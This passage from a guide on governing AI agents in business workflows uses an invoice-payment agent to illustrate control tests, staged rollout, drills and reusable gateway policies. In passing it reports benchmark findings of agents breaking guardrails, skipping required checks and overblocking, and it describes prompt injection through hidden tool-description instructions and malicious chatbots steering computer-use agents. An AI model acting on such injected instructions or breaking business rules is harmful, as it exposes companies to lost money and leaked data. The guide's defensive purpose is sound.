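The calculation assumes that the clerks know how to process an invoice. IMDA warns that agents take over entry-level tasks that used to train new staff, so a company may eventually have nobody who can perform a critical process by hand. The risk is greater when an agent rarely fails, because years may pass before anyone notices that the skill is gone.

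IMDA recommends that organisations identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practice to keep them. At Maria's company, each clerk could process ten invoices a week without the agent, which would take about 80 minutes at eight minutes each. These should include part deliveries and disputed amounts, since clerks learn little from simple invoices. New clerks should do more of this work before they start approving the agent's payments.

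People who take over work from an agent also need the access, equipment and instructions to do it. A company that automates its payments may remove the clerks' access to the bank, let their security devices expire or stop updating the written procedure. It can keep all three available without giving everyone permanent payment rights, for example by storing emergency credentials that two people must unlock together.

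Some companies will decide that manual work is no longer realistic because they process too many invoices or have too few staff. They need another fallback, such as a fixed workflow for simple invoices or an outside payment firm. Either takes time to set up, so the company has to arrange one while the agent is still working.

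## Testing the controls before and after launch

Before the invoice agent goes live, Maria's company needs to know whether the agent usually follows the rules and whether the controls would stop it if it broke them. A good result on one question is little evidence about the other.

### Why good behaviour doesn't prove that the controls work

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 test invoices and proposes the right action every time. The result would be the same if an engineer had accidentally switched off the $10,000 limit, because the agent never proposed a payment that the limit should block.

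Good behaviour also depends on what the model can see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested requests that looked reasonable to the model but broke company policy because of facts the model didn't have. The models broke policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. If the company blocklisted a supplier yesterday and the agent can't see the list, a better model won't help, so the policy check has to look for the supplier on the list.

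Some tools carry out any well-formed request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline tool that checks only whether a reservation exists, so it cancels reservations even when the airline's policy forbids it. The tool returns no error, so the mistake can go unnoticed. A company can find such tools by sending each of its tools a forbidden request in a test environment.

A new check may not reduce errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer service conversations with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without extra checks, the agent made a change when it should have made none in 11.1% of all conversations. Im found no significant reduction in these errors when a small language model verified each change before it ran. In the cases Im traced, the verifier rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out facts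 such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

### Seven tests for the invoice agent

The simplest way to test the controls is without the model. Song recommends testing the code around a model with canned responses. At Maria's company, a script can send the tool calls that a deceived or faulty agent might send, using copies of the payment and bank systems that can't move real money.

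| Test | What the tester does | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Proposes a $900 payment as invoice-agent, with a certificate from an unknown authority | The gateway refuses the connection and records the attempt |
| Excess delegation | Proposes a $1,500 payment for Daniel, whose limit is $1,000 | The policy refuses it |
| Changed bank details | Proposes a $300 payment to a new account, then submits Maria's approval | The payment waits, and the system rejects her approval because the agent is acting for her |
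| Split payments | Proposes ten payments of $1,900 to one supplier | Two go through and eight wait |
| Absent approver | Leaves a $7,400 request unanswered past its deadline | The request goes to another authorised reviewer or expires, and no money moves |
| Unavailable log | Proposes a $900 payment while the log can't accept entries | The system refuses it |
| Duplicate payment | Withholds the bank's first reply, then enters the same invoice again | The bank pays once, and the policy refuses the second entry |

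Each test needs a matching legitimate request, such as a $900 payment to the account on file while everything is working. Otherwise, a system that blocks too much could look safe. The strictest policy in Uchibeke's public game stopped every attack, but it would also have stopped every payment.

The tester should check the result in the test bank's records, not in the agent's description of what it did, because conversations can be misleading. In Im's study, human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes. A language model that judged the transcripts passed at least ten of them, with or without the policy. A stronger model passed six without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

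A simple rule also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. Someone has to specify the expected result in advance, as in the table. If the task called for a payment, the rule would accept one to the wrong account, so the tests must also compare the amount and account.

Permissions need to be tested with real user accounts. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, with seven user accounts and four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those users couldn't see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the agent's answers with those it gave authorised users. Maria's company could use the same method to check whether Daniel can access her work.

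### GovernBench

The largest of these control tests is GovernBench, which *VeriWeave Govern* introduces to evaluate its own system. VeriWeave allows an action, refuses it or sends it for review, and may require evidence such as an approved change ticket.

GovernBench has 60,000 artificial cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds (starting values that each produce a different set). They cover public administration, health care, financial services, software engineering and office work. A fixed set of rules labels each case with the correct decision. Some cases include outdated evidence, forged signatures or a tool that looks harmless but has risky effects.

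VeriWeave made the correct decision in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have refused or sent for review. Ordinary role-based rules were right in 58.6% of cases and let through 71.4% of attacks. Attribute-based rules were right in 49.5% and let through 85.7%.

The comparison favours VeriWeave because the same people built the system and the test. The test's labels follow the rules on evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces, and the simpler systems couldn't represent those rules. The near-perfect score is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that their rules would suit a real company.

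The developers also removed one control at a time, and a company can learn more from those results. Without the evidence check, the system wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. Without the rule that a refusal overrides a permission, it wrongly allowed 21%, and without the check for contradictory evidence, less than 0.1%. Maria's company can do the same in its test environment. If it switches off a control and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that control.

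#### Unsafe actions against unnecessary reviews

Two people judged a separate set of 150 invented cases, based on EU and Austrian law, so this test didn't rely on the developers' own labels. Neither person saw the other's answers or any system's decisions. They agreed on every case, allowing 80, sending 20 for review and refusing 50.

VeriWeave matched them in 120 cases. It allowed no unsafe actions, but it sent 30 of the 80 legitimate ones for review. Open Policy Agent and Cedar had the same totals with equivalent rules. If Maria's agent handled 300 legitimate invoices a day and the checks held the same share for review, reviewers would get about 110 unnecessary requests and have less time for the suspicious ones.

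Gemma 4 31B, a language model, did better on this set. It matched the two people's decisions in 146 cases and allowed no unsafe actions. It sent one legitimate action for review, along with three that it should have refused. The developers didn't test Gemma on GovernBench's manipulated evidence, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to an attack. A company could use a model like this to find rules that are too cautious, while still using fixed rules to make the decisions.

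The perfect agreement between the two judges suggests the cases were clearer than real ones. In Im's study, two people reading the same policy initially agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied, and in 74% after discussing the criteria.

### Testing for safe failure

Sure's CAGE-1 framework has 12 areas to score, including behaviour during failures. To test this, the evaluator introduces a fault, such as an outdated source, a corrupted memory, a missing approval or an incomplete log. The system should then hold, narrow, refuse or escalate the action, isolate the bad data, or keep the prepared action from taking effect.

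The evaluator then corrects the fault and repeats the request. In Sure's $75,000 payment example, the system must now release the payment, because the missing approval has been added. This second run catches a control that blocks the payment even when it has been approved.

Sure scores each area from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody manages the behaviour |
| 1 | It depends on people |
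| 2 | The company has documented it but not consistently automated it |
| 3 | Software enforces it |
| 4 | Software enforces it, and the company monitors it and can replay it |

High-risk areas need at least a 3 before launch, so a prompt that tells the agent to stop when an approval is missing would not be enough. Sure's cases are invented and include no measurements, so CAGE-1 is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that agents with high scores cause fewer losses.

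### How well current agents follow business rules

Public benchmarks mostly measure the agent's behaviour. The τ-bench family, from the customer service company Sierra, requires an agent to follow a written policy while helping a simulated customer. *𝜏-knowledge*, also from Sierra, reports that leading models routinely complete over 80% of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom tests.

A newer banking test is harder because the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model completed 25.5% of tasks on the first try in March 2026, and a later model completed 37.4%. By early December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' independent *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard with 51.3%. The test set-ups may differ, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

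Sierra also reports the share of tasks that a model completes in all four attempts. For the model that completed 37.4% of tasks on the first try, this share was 20.6%. It would be only about 2% if every attempt at every task had the same independent 37.4% chance of success. The model therefore handles some tasks reliably and usually fails others, so it is worth finding out which invoices belong in each group.

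AutomationBench sets agents 657 tasks in simulated business software and measures separately whether they achieve the objectives and whether they break guardrails. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that in July every model tested broke guardrails, on average between 0.46 and 1.26 times per task. The models did worst in finance, where they completed about a third of the objectives, compared with around 60% in support and operations.

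On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard, the top score for objectives completed without violations rose from 48.6% in July to 79.3% by late November. The leading model, Gemini 4 Neon, completed 94% of objectives, including those with violations. Some much older and smaller models had almost no violations, probably because they did little of the work.

EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of longer office tasks, shows how small mistakes add up. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the leading model passed 79% of individual checks but only 51% of whole tasks. The developers' earlier paper, *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, tested 14 models and found that the best model refused only 53.9% of tasks that were impossible to complete properly.

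Agents often break rules by skipping a required step. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models in six areas, and 76% of failed checks involved a required tool call that the agent never made. An invoice agent could fail the same way by paying without looking up the supplier's record. An ordering rule that requires the lookup before payment would prevent this.

These scores show that a model can finish most of its work and still break rules. The scores are rising quickly, and none of them estimates the error rate of an agent that only pays invoices.

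### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose the agent processes 300 varied test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong would still process 300 test invoices without a mistake about one time in 20. After such a test, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 0.99%, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. At 300 invoices a day, an agent with that error rate would make about three mistakes a day.

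A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first row applies to the 150 human-judged cases, only 70 of which a system should not have allowed. The third row applies to the $2,000 limit. In the earlier example, that limit matched the cost of review on the assumption that the agent got one payment in 300 wrong. Maria's company would need about 900 error-free payments to support that assumption. A single failure in 300 trials raises the possible failure rate to about 1.6%.

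The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Sending the same $12,000 payment to a fixed policy 300 times proves no more than sending it once. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who look for cases the tests missed.

### From shadow running to unreviewed payments

In a shadow run, the agent receives real invoices and proposes payments, but nothing it proposes takes effect. Clerks keep paying the invoices, and the company compares their decisions with the agent's. Someone has to investigate each difference, because the mistake may be the clerk's.

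The VeriWeave developers also recommend introducing the checks gradually. The company first only records actions, then has the checks make decisions without enforcing them, then enforces the clearest decisions, and finally covers more kinds of action. The first two stages block nothing, so they are safe only if something else is holding the payments.

According to IMDA, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) released coding agents in stages, with limits on users, tools and systems. From October 2025, only GovTech staff could use the agents, on lower-risk systems and without outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. During this stage, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved tool servers. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

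Maria's company could use stages like these, with thresholds adjusted to its own losses:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose payments that nobody sends | Every control test passes, and staff have explained every difference from the clerks' decisions |
| Supervised | Prepare payments for people to approve | 900 small payments in a row need no correction |
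| Limited | Pay up to $500 without review | Three months of random audits find no wrong payment |
| Full | Pay up to $2,000 without review | None |

The owner should decide when to widen the agent's autonomy, but software should be able to withdraw it immediately. An ordinary mistake can count towards a monthly error budget. But if a payment reaches a changed account without approval, a control has failed, and the agent should return to the supervised stage even if its other 10,000 payments were correct.

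### Retesting after a change

Song treats every model change as a new release that needs testing. IMDA's triggers for review also include changed tools, a new business context, worse performance and new regulation.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Every safety case and a sample of ordinary invoices |
| Model | All behaviour tests, then a short shadow run |
| Tool | The permission review, the control tests for that tool and the behaviour tests |
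| Payment policy | All control tests, plus a replay of past requests to list every decision that would change |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements. A company can reasonably require fewer meetings and signatures for these changes, but it should still run the safety tests. In an example Song constructed, a prompt edit raises an agent's overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, so a company that looked only at that rate would release the edit. But the agent also starts publishing customer reviews that contain personal data, in 3 of 20 cases.

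Song requires every safety case to pass in each of three to five runs. Each real failure also becomes a permanent test. After the tests, the company can give the new version a small share of invoices before giving it the rest.

### Timed drills

A drill shows whether people can stop the agent and carry on without it. The company runs a copy of the agent with invented payments, triggers an alarm without warning the staff on duty, and records the times:

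```text
02:00   Alarm sounds
02:11   Engineer reads it
02:14   Engineer runs the stop command
02:15   Last queued payment reaches the test bank
```

Stopping the agent took 15 minutes, measured from the alarm to the last action that took effect. At ten actions a minute, the agent could have taken 150 more actions in that time. The stop command took only one of those minutes, so an automatic pause would help much more than a faster command.

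The testers should also try the revoked credentials, including those of any sub-agents, to confirm they no longer work. In the recovery part of the drill, clerks pay the day's urgent invoices by hand and work out which of the agent's unfinished payments went through. The company should time this too.

### Five measures to keep

Once the agent is live, its owner should track at least these measures:

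| Measure | How to calculate it | Where to find the data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly allowed actions | Unsafe actions that went through ÷ all unsafe actions proposed | Random audits, supplier complaints and planted tests |
| Wrongly blocked actions | Legitimate actions refused or sent for unnecessary review ÷ all legitimate actions proposed | A second check of refused and reviewed requests |
| Review delay | Time from request to decision, for the typical request and the slowest 5% | The approval log |
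| Unrecorded actions | Actions with no matching log entry ÷ all actions found | The bank statement and other systems' own records |
| Time to stop | Time from the alarm to the last action that took effect | Drills and real incidents |

The choice of denominator affects how safe the controls appear. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, five are unsafe, and two of those go through. The company could report that it wrongly allowed 0.2% of payments, even though its controls missed 40% of the unsafe ones. GovernBench's false-allow rate divides by all cases, so adding harmless cases would lower it without making the system safer.

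The owner should look at wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions together, because a system can eliminate wrongly allowed actions by sending everything for review. Song sets a limit on unnecessary refusals and escalations for this reason. The VeriWeave developers also recommend tracking each reviewer's workload and the most common reasons for escalation. If half of the unnecessary reviews come from suppliers whose names are spelled differently in two systems, correcting the records will help more than loosening the payment rules.

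## Reusing the controls in other workflows and tools

Once the invoice agent is working, the IT team at Maria's company wants an agent to handle requests for access to company systems, and the recruitment team wants one to sort job applications. With almost no changes, both teams can reuse the code that checks an agent's certificate or writes a log entry. Neither team needs the $2,000 payment limit, because their agents don't spend money.

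A control pattern is an arrangement of checks that a new team can copy to solve one recurring control problem, with stated conditions for its use.

### What a reusable pattern must specify

| Part | What it states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The harm that the checks should prevent | A team adds the checks where that harm can't occur |
| Conditions | What must be true for the checks to work | A team compares an account with the one on file, although its agent can edit the file |
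| Required inputs | The facts the checks need and where they come from | The agent supplies the facts that decide its own request |
| Decision rule | When to allow, refuse or review an action | Each team interprets the pattern differently |
| Evidence produced | What the log must show afterwards | Nobody can tell whether the check ran |
| Failure response | What happens when a check can't finish | The action goes ahead during an outage |
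| Known limits | The harm that can still get through | A team removes another control that it still needs |

*Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Aurelius and Vitruvius, describes SP-047, a pattern published by Open Security Architecture. The pattern lists when to use it, when not to, what it assumes and which difficulties to expect. But it covers a company's whole agent platform, so it has no decision rule for a particular payment. A company also needs narrower patterns that its engineers can implement directly in software.

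### A complete pattern: approval for a change of payee

The checks on the $7,400 invoice can become a pattern that any team making payments could use:

```text
APPROVAL FOR A CHANGE OF PAYEE                     Version 1.0

PROBLEM
  A forged message redirects a payment to a criminal's account.

This pattern applies when the company has paid the payee before, the paying agent can't edit the payee's record, and every payment passes through an enforcement point. It isn't suitable for a first payment, when the company has no earlier account or trusted phone number to rely on.

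REQUIRED INPUTS
  Login system     Agent, user and reviewer
  Tool call        Payee, amount and proposed account
  Payee's record   Account and phone number on file, when each
                   last changed, and who changed it
  Staff records    Reviewer's approval limit

The workflow refuses a payment if a required input is missing. It marks a payment for review if the proposed account differs from the one on file, or if the account on file changed in the past 30 days and no reviewer has confirmed it with the payee. The ordinary payment rules apply to all other payments, and can still refuse a payment marked for review.

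The reviewer is someone other than the person the agent is acting for, has not edited the payee's record or the payment, and is authorised to approve the amount. The reviewer phones the payee on a number that is at least 90 days old. An approval covers one payment and does not change the payee's record.

EVIDENCE PRODUCED
  Both accounts, and the source of the new one
  Number called, time of the call and the payee's answer
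  Reviewer, screen shown, decision, policy version, bank's result

FAILURE RESPONSE
  No answer           Hold the payment and call again
  Deadline passes     Pass to another reviewer or let it expire
  Payee denies change Reject, block the new account for every
                      agent, and look for earlier payments to it

The check has known limits. A criminal may control the payee's phone, or a reviewer may report a call that never took place. A false invoice with unchanged bank details will also pass.

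SET LOCALLY
  The 30 and 90 days, the deadline and the list of reviewers
```

The 90-day rule protects against a forger who might email a "new phone number" for Northgate and send the new bank account a week later. If a clerk has already updated the record, Helen's call to the number on file reaches the forger. When the only number is recent, she needs another way to check the new account, such as through a contact at the supplier whom colleagues have met.

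The pattern is easy to reuse in payroll, where a forged email may claim that an employee has changed banks. The payee is an employee, HR owns the record, and the reviewer can ask the employee in person. The pattern doesn't suit refunds to one-time customers, because the company may have no earlier account or phone number to check.

### Describing actions in a common form

A pattern is hard to reuse if every tool describes the same action differently. One program might call a payment "create_bill_payment" and give the amount in cents, while another calls it "transfer" and uses dollars. Raghav and colleagues propose translating such requests into one form with a principal, an action, a resource and a context. For business workflows, it is useful to spell out what the context must contain:

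| Field | Invoice agent | Access agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | invoice-agent, for Maria | access-agent, for Daniel |
| Operation | Pay | Grant access |
| Object | Account ending 9052 | Payroll records, read-only |
| Value | $7,400 | Records of 600 employees, for 30 days |
| Reversibility | Low | Partial |
| Data source | Emailed invoice | Request from a signed-in employee |

An adapter is a small program that translates one tool's requests into this form. When the company replaces its accounting software, it writes a new adapter and keeps its payment rules. The adapter should take the reversibility rating from a list the company maintains, because a deceived agent could describe a bank transfer as easy to undo.

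A correct rule can fail if a faulty adapter passes it the wrong data. If a tool sends 7,400 dollars and the adapter reads the number as cents, the policy is applied to a payment of $74 and the amount limit doesn't apply. Engineers should test every adapter with amounts on both sides of each limit, and the adapter should reject any operation it doesn't recognise.

A shared gateway can run the adapters and apply the rules. The company keeps these rules in versioned policy files, with the common ones in a base file that each workflow's own file builds on:

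```text
base, version 12
  REFUSE  if the agent's identity fails verification
  REFUSE  if a required fact is missing
  REFUSE  if the log can't accept an entry

payments, version 31       uses base, version 12
  REVIEW  if the amount is above $2,000
  ...

access, version 4          uses base, version 12
  REVIEW  if the system holds sensitive personal data
  ...
```

A workflow's file may add restrictions to the base file but can't remove any. It names the version of the base file it uses, so an edit made for the IT team doesn't unexpectedly change how payments work. A correction to the base file also reaches payments only when someone adopts the new version, so the company needs a deadline for adopting it.

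Some rules need to do more than allow or refuse. In Raghav and colleagues' design, a policy check returns a decision and a set of obligations, which are things the system must also do:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π the policies, d the decision and Γ the obligations. For Daniel's request, the result might be "allow" with an obligation to notify the owner of the payroll system. If the gateway can't carry out an obligation that it must meet before it allows the request, such as hiding employees' bank details, it should refuse the request.

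The log can use the same common fields, with each workflow adding its own, such as an invoice number or a job reference.

### What MCP standardises and what it leaves to the company

The Model Context Protocol already provides part of this common form. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, servers offer tools, readable data and prompt templates, and exchange messages in a standard format called JSON-RPC 2.0. One gateway can therefore read calls to many different tools. The protocol doesn't decide what a company should permit:

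| MCP standardises | The company decides |
|---|---|
| How software finds and calls a tool | Which servers and tools its agents may use |
| How a call presents its arguments | Which amounts, accounts or people are acceptable |
| How a tool returns its result | What to log and how long to keep it |
| How to use access tokens, if the server adopts the authorisation rules | Who may do what, and when a person must approve |

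Aurelius and Vitruvius describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers, which overstates the protection because MCP's authorisation rules are optional. Their warning about tool descriptions is more helpful. The model reads each tool's description, so a malicious server can hide instructions there that the user never sees, a risk that ordinary programming interfaces don't share.

They recommend a registry that records each tool's owner, risk rating, data classification, approved uses and permitted agents. The company should also save the description it approved for each tool and block the tool if that description changes.

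IMDA suggests using the MCP layer to filter sensitive data, log every interaction and restrict agents to trusted servers. GovTech's experience shows that convenience affects whether such a layer is practical. The first version GovTech built required complex development containers on each programmer's computer and infrastructure that teams had to host themselves. GovTech replaced these with sandboxes built into the coding tools and, where available, a gateway that Cloudflare manages. It is starting with the design tool Figma and plans to add other tools according to demand and risk.

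### Moving the controls to IT access and recruitment

For the two new agents, the company can keep its methods for identity, enforcement and logging, but it has to set the rest again:

| Control | Reuse | Invoice payments | IT access requests | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same method | invoice-agent, for Maria | access-agent, for Daniel | hiring-agent, for a recruiter |
| Enforcement | Same method | Gateway holds the payment | Gateway holds the change of access | Gateway holds the invitation or rejection |
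| Logging | Same core fields | Amount, account, approver | System, duration, approver | Application, score, recruiter's decision |
| Threshold | Set again | $2,000 | Standard access for the job passes, and sensitive data needs review | A person decides every rejection |
| Reviewer | Set again | A clerk who can phone the supplier | The owner of the data | A recruiter who understands the job |
| Harm | Set again | Lost money | Exposed data or a damaged system | An unfair decision about a person |
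| Reversibility | Set again | The bank may not recover the money | Withdrawing access doesn't erase what someone has read | Another person may already have the job |
| Legal duties | Set again | Accounting and tax records | Data protection | Employment and data protection law, and possibly the EU AI Act's high-risk rules |

#### IT access requests

Dayos lets its agent handle access requests without an engineer but forbids it to modify permissions. IMDA doesn't explain how to distinguish the two, and granting access usually changes somebody's permissions. Maria's company needs a clearer rule. The agent could add an employee to a group that the data's owner has approved for that job, but only a person could change the group's permissions.

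Access requests need an equivalent of the rule against split payments. Permission to create suppliers and permission to approve payments may each be harmless, but an employee with both could invent a supplier and pay it, so the access agent has to check each request against the employee's existing permissions. Access should also expire, because people more often keep permissions they no longer need than ask to give them up.

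#### Recruitment

Recruitment needs a different safe default, because holding an application until after the closing date has the same effect as rejecting it. If a check fails, the system should keep the candidate under consideration and alert a recruiter.

Reviewers must also check some of the cases that the agent didn't select. If recruiters see only the 20 candidates that an agent ranks highest out of 400, they can't find a good candidate at number 150. They also need to assess a random sample of the other 380 without seeing the agent's scores.

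Some harm is visible only across many decisions. Suppose the agent recommends 30 of 200 applicants (15%) from one group and 15 of 200 (7.5%) from another. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, so checking individual actions won't reveal the difference. Someone should investigate it, although it isn't proof of unfair treatment. The company may need data about applicants' backgrounds to make this comparison, and should keep that data away from the agent.

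X0PA lets recruiters override its agents' recommendations and can use their feedback to refine the system. This is useful when an agent has wrongly assessed a candidate with an unusual career. It could also train the agent to repeat a recruiter's prejudices, because an override shows which candidate the recruiter preferred, not which one would have done the job well.

### Where reuse fails

#### The same name with different effects

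Suppose the company classifies a tool called "delete_user" as reversible because its chat system keeps deleted accounts for 30 days. The IT team then connects a file system whose "delete_user" tool erases the person's files immediately. A policy that identifies tools only by name would treat both deletions as reversible.

Rules should therefore refer to a particular server, tool and version, and engineers should test what the tool does before they classify it. A control built for one version of an agent framework may not work in the next. Aurelius and Vitruvius warn that popular agent frameworks often release incompatible changes.

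#### Agents that operate a screen

A gateway can read "pay $7,400 to account 9052", but a computer-use agent may send only "click at position 412, 630". Ordinary code can't determine from that instruction whether the agent is making a payment or closing a window.

Google and several Singapore government agencies tested computer-use agents for possible public services. According to IMDA, malicious chatbots sometimes got an agent to open arbitrary web addresses. In tests on applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. It sometimes treated everything it had received as required information. The agent also had trouble copying long replies accurately because it read them from screenshots.

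A list of permitted websites limits which sites a screen-operating agent can visit, but not what it does on them. The company should give the agent its own restricted login to each application. In accounts payable, that login could let the agent fill in a payment form but not submit it. The agent would submit the payment through a defined tool call that the gateway can check. If the application can't separate preparing a payment from sending it, the company shouldn't use a screen-operating agent for payments.

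#### Agents inside purchased software

Many business applications now include agents that the supplier runs. The customer may not see the agents' prompts, reasoning or tool calls, and the supplier has usually tested them only within its own product.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts these agents to their own platforms by default. Under such a rule, an agent in recruitment software could summarise applications there but couldn't create an employee in the payroll system. This limits the damage from untested combinations of products, but it doesn't protect against mistakes inside a platform. A payroll supplier's agent could still pay the wrong person. If the supplier doesn't provide usable limits and logs for an action that serious, the customer should switch the feature off.

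MSD also sorts agents into five levels of agency, taking into account their actions and permissions, the data they can use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels must go to a company-wide architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels and is building policy enforcement into its AI gateway before enabling them.

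The levels of agency let a company apply similar scrutiny to similar agents in different departments. But an agent with little freedom to act can still do serious harm. A recruitment agent that only ranks applicants changes no records and sends no messages, yet it may determine which applications anyone reads. The company should consider the severity of a mistake as well as the agent's level of agency.

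#### New users and more agents

Controls designed for employees may be too weak when outsiders use the same system. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents access to as much company information as possible. It gave its agent for answering the public's questions a separate, selected set of information, and employees now check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. This manual check is sensible for a demonstration but would be slow for a busy customer service desk.

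When a company copies an agent, the copies' separate budgets add up, so ten departments' invoice agents need a shared budget. The company should also test the agents running together because, as Telukunta and colleagues point out, a safeguard for one agent gives no assurance about how hundreds will interact.

#### Conflicting policies

IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Inside one company, the rule that a refusal overrides a permission resolves the conflict, but the support agent may still promise customers refunds that the company won't pay. It should check the limit before it makes an offer.

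Choosing the stricter rule doesn't always work between companies. Maria's company requires a phone call to confirm a new bank account, but a supplier may forbid its staff to discuss bank details by phone. If both follow their rules, nobody can approve the payment. The companies could agree on another method, such as confirmation through a supplier portal that both already use. They should specify the method in their contract, along with who keeps which logs and who pays for an agent's mistake.

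### A central gateway or controls in each application

Sure (2026) argues in *AGL-1* that companies should build a shared governance layer, because otherwise every AI application has to solve access, approval and logging separately. In the organisation Kumar and colleagues describe, the gateway needs one registration with the company's login system instead of one for each server, and staff can withdraw a departing employee's access in one place. When a security review asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, a single query produced the answer.

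The hardest part was persuading every team to use the gateway instead of building its own access system. Once the gateway existed, adding a server was easier because the team only had to register it and include shared code that verifies tokens.

If a shared gateway fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year. Twenty applications with separate controls of the same reliability would each lose 8.8 hours too, but usually at different times. A mistake in a shared rule also affects every workflow that uses it. The company can reduce both risks by running a spare gateway and trying each new rule on one workflow first.

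The gateway may also lack information that an application has. For example, the payment system may show that a supplier has disputed an invoice, or the HR system may show that an employee leaves on Friday. Copying this information to the gateway creates more data to protect and keep up to date. Kumar and colleagues propose that the gateway control which people and agents may reach a tool, while the application controls which data they may use.

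For Maria's company, the gateway should verify identities, restrict tools and record every call. The payment system should also enforce the $2,000 limit and the rule about changed accounts, so that both still apply if an agent bypasses the gateway. A company with only one agent and one important tool may not need a separate gateway.

Dependence on a supplier is another drawback. Sure notes that the large cloud companies now sell agent registries, gateways and policy controls, but that these remain fragmented and specific to each supplier. A company can make it easier to switch suppliers later by keeping its action descriptions, policies and logs in formats it can export. It should also keep past requests with the correct decisions, to test whether a new supplier's gateway makes the same decisions.

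### Catalogues of controls

A company can extend controls it already has to cover agents instead of starting a separate programme for them. The second release of SP-047, dated March 2026, covers subjects such as isolation, tools, communication between agents, spending and incident response. It links them to SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls that many organisations already use.

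Aurelius and Vitruvius also divide the work among developers, architects and business owners. They think the business owner's most important task is deciding which actions an agent may take alone, because developers without instructions tend to give it full autonomy. In accounts payable, the finance department should therefore choose the $2,000 limit, and the engineers should enforce it.

SP-047 is less useful for agents inside purchased software. It advises against using the pattern when a company relies entirely on managed products such as Microsoft Copilot, although some of the controls apply as soon as an agent can use tools. Using it as an audit checklist also takes some care, because the diagram gives a count of 33 controls but the list contains 35.

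NIST is developing its own adaptations of SP 800-53, which it calls overlays. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for a particular use, adds guidance and can fill in values that the general control leaves open. For example, an overlay for payment agents could require logs to be kept for 12 months where the general control doesn't specify a period.

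NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but neither is ready. It originally aimed to publish its first public draft, for one use case, early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only a January annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST gives résumé review as an example of predictive AI, so that outline may help the recruitment team before an agent overlay appears. The overlays will be voluntary.

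ISACA's *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026) offers a set of controls, a checklist for secure default settings and a guide to classifying data. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 security chiefs met weekly to write another toolkit. For now, Maria's company could use SP-047 to look for missing controls and write its own narrow patterns for payments, access and hiring.

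### Evidence from live workflows

The case for reuse rests mainly on engineering arguments and companies' accounts of their own systems. Kumar and colleagues call their main ideas "directly transferable" to other organisations, but they report on one deployment and don't measure the result of moving the design elsewhere. IMDA describes MSD's review process but doesn't give error rates before and after. GovernBench covers five kinds of work but uses artificial cases.

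Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 public deployments of agents and placed all of them in the lowest band of their maturity scale. They measured how developed each organisation's controls appeared, not whether a control still works in another workflow or tool. A low score may partly reflect how little a company has published.

Maria's company can collect better evidence as it extends the shared controls to more teams. If ten teams are due to adopt them, it could choose five at random to start first and compare their wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions with those of the other five. The same auditors should check both groups, because better logging alone could make the first group appear to have more errors. The result would still apply only to those teams' work. The access agent should start with its own shadow run, since 900 correct invoice payments are no evidence that it will give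 the right people access to payroll records.
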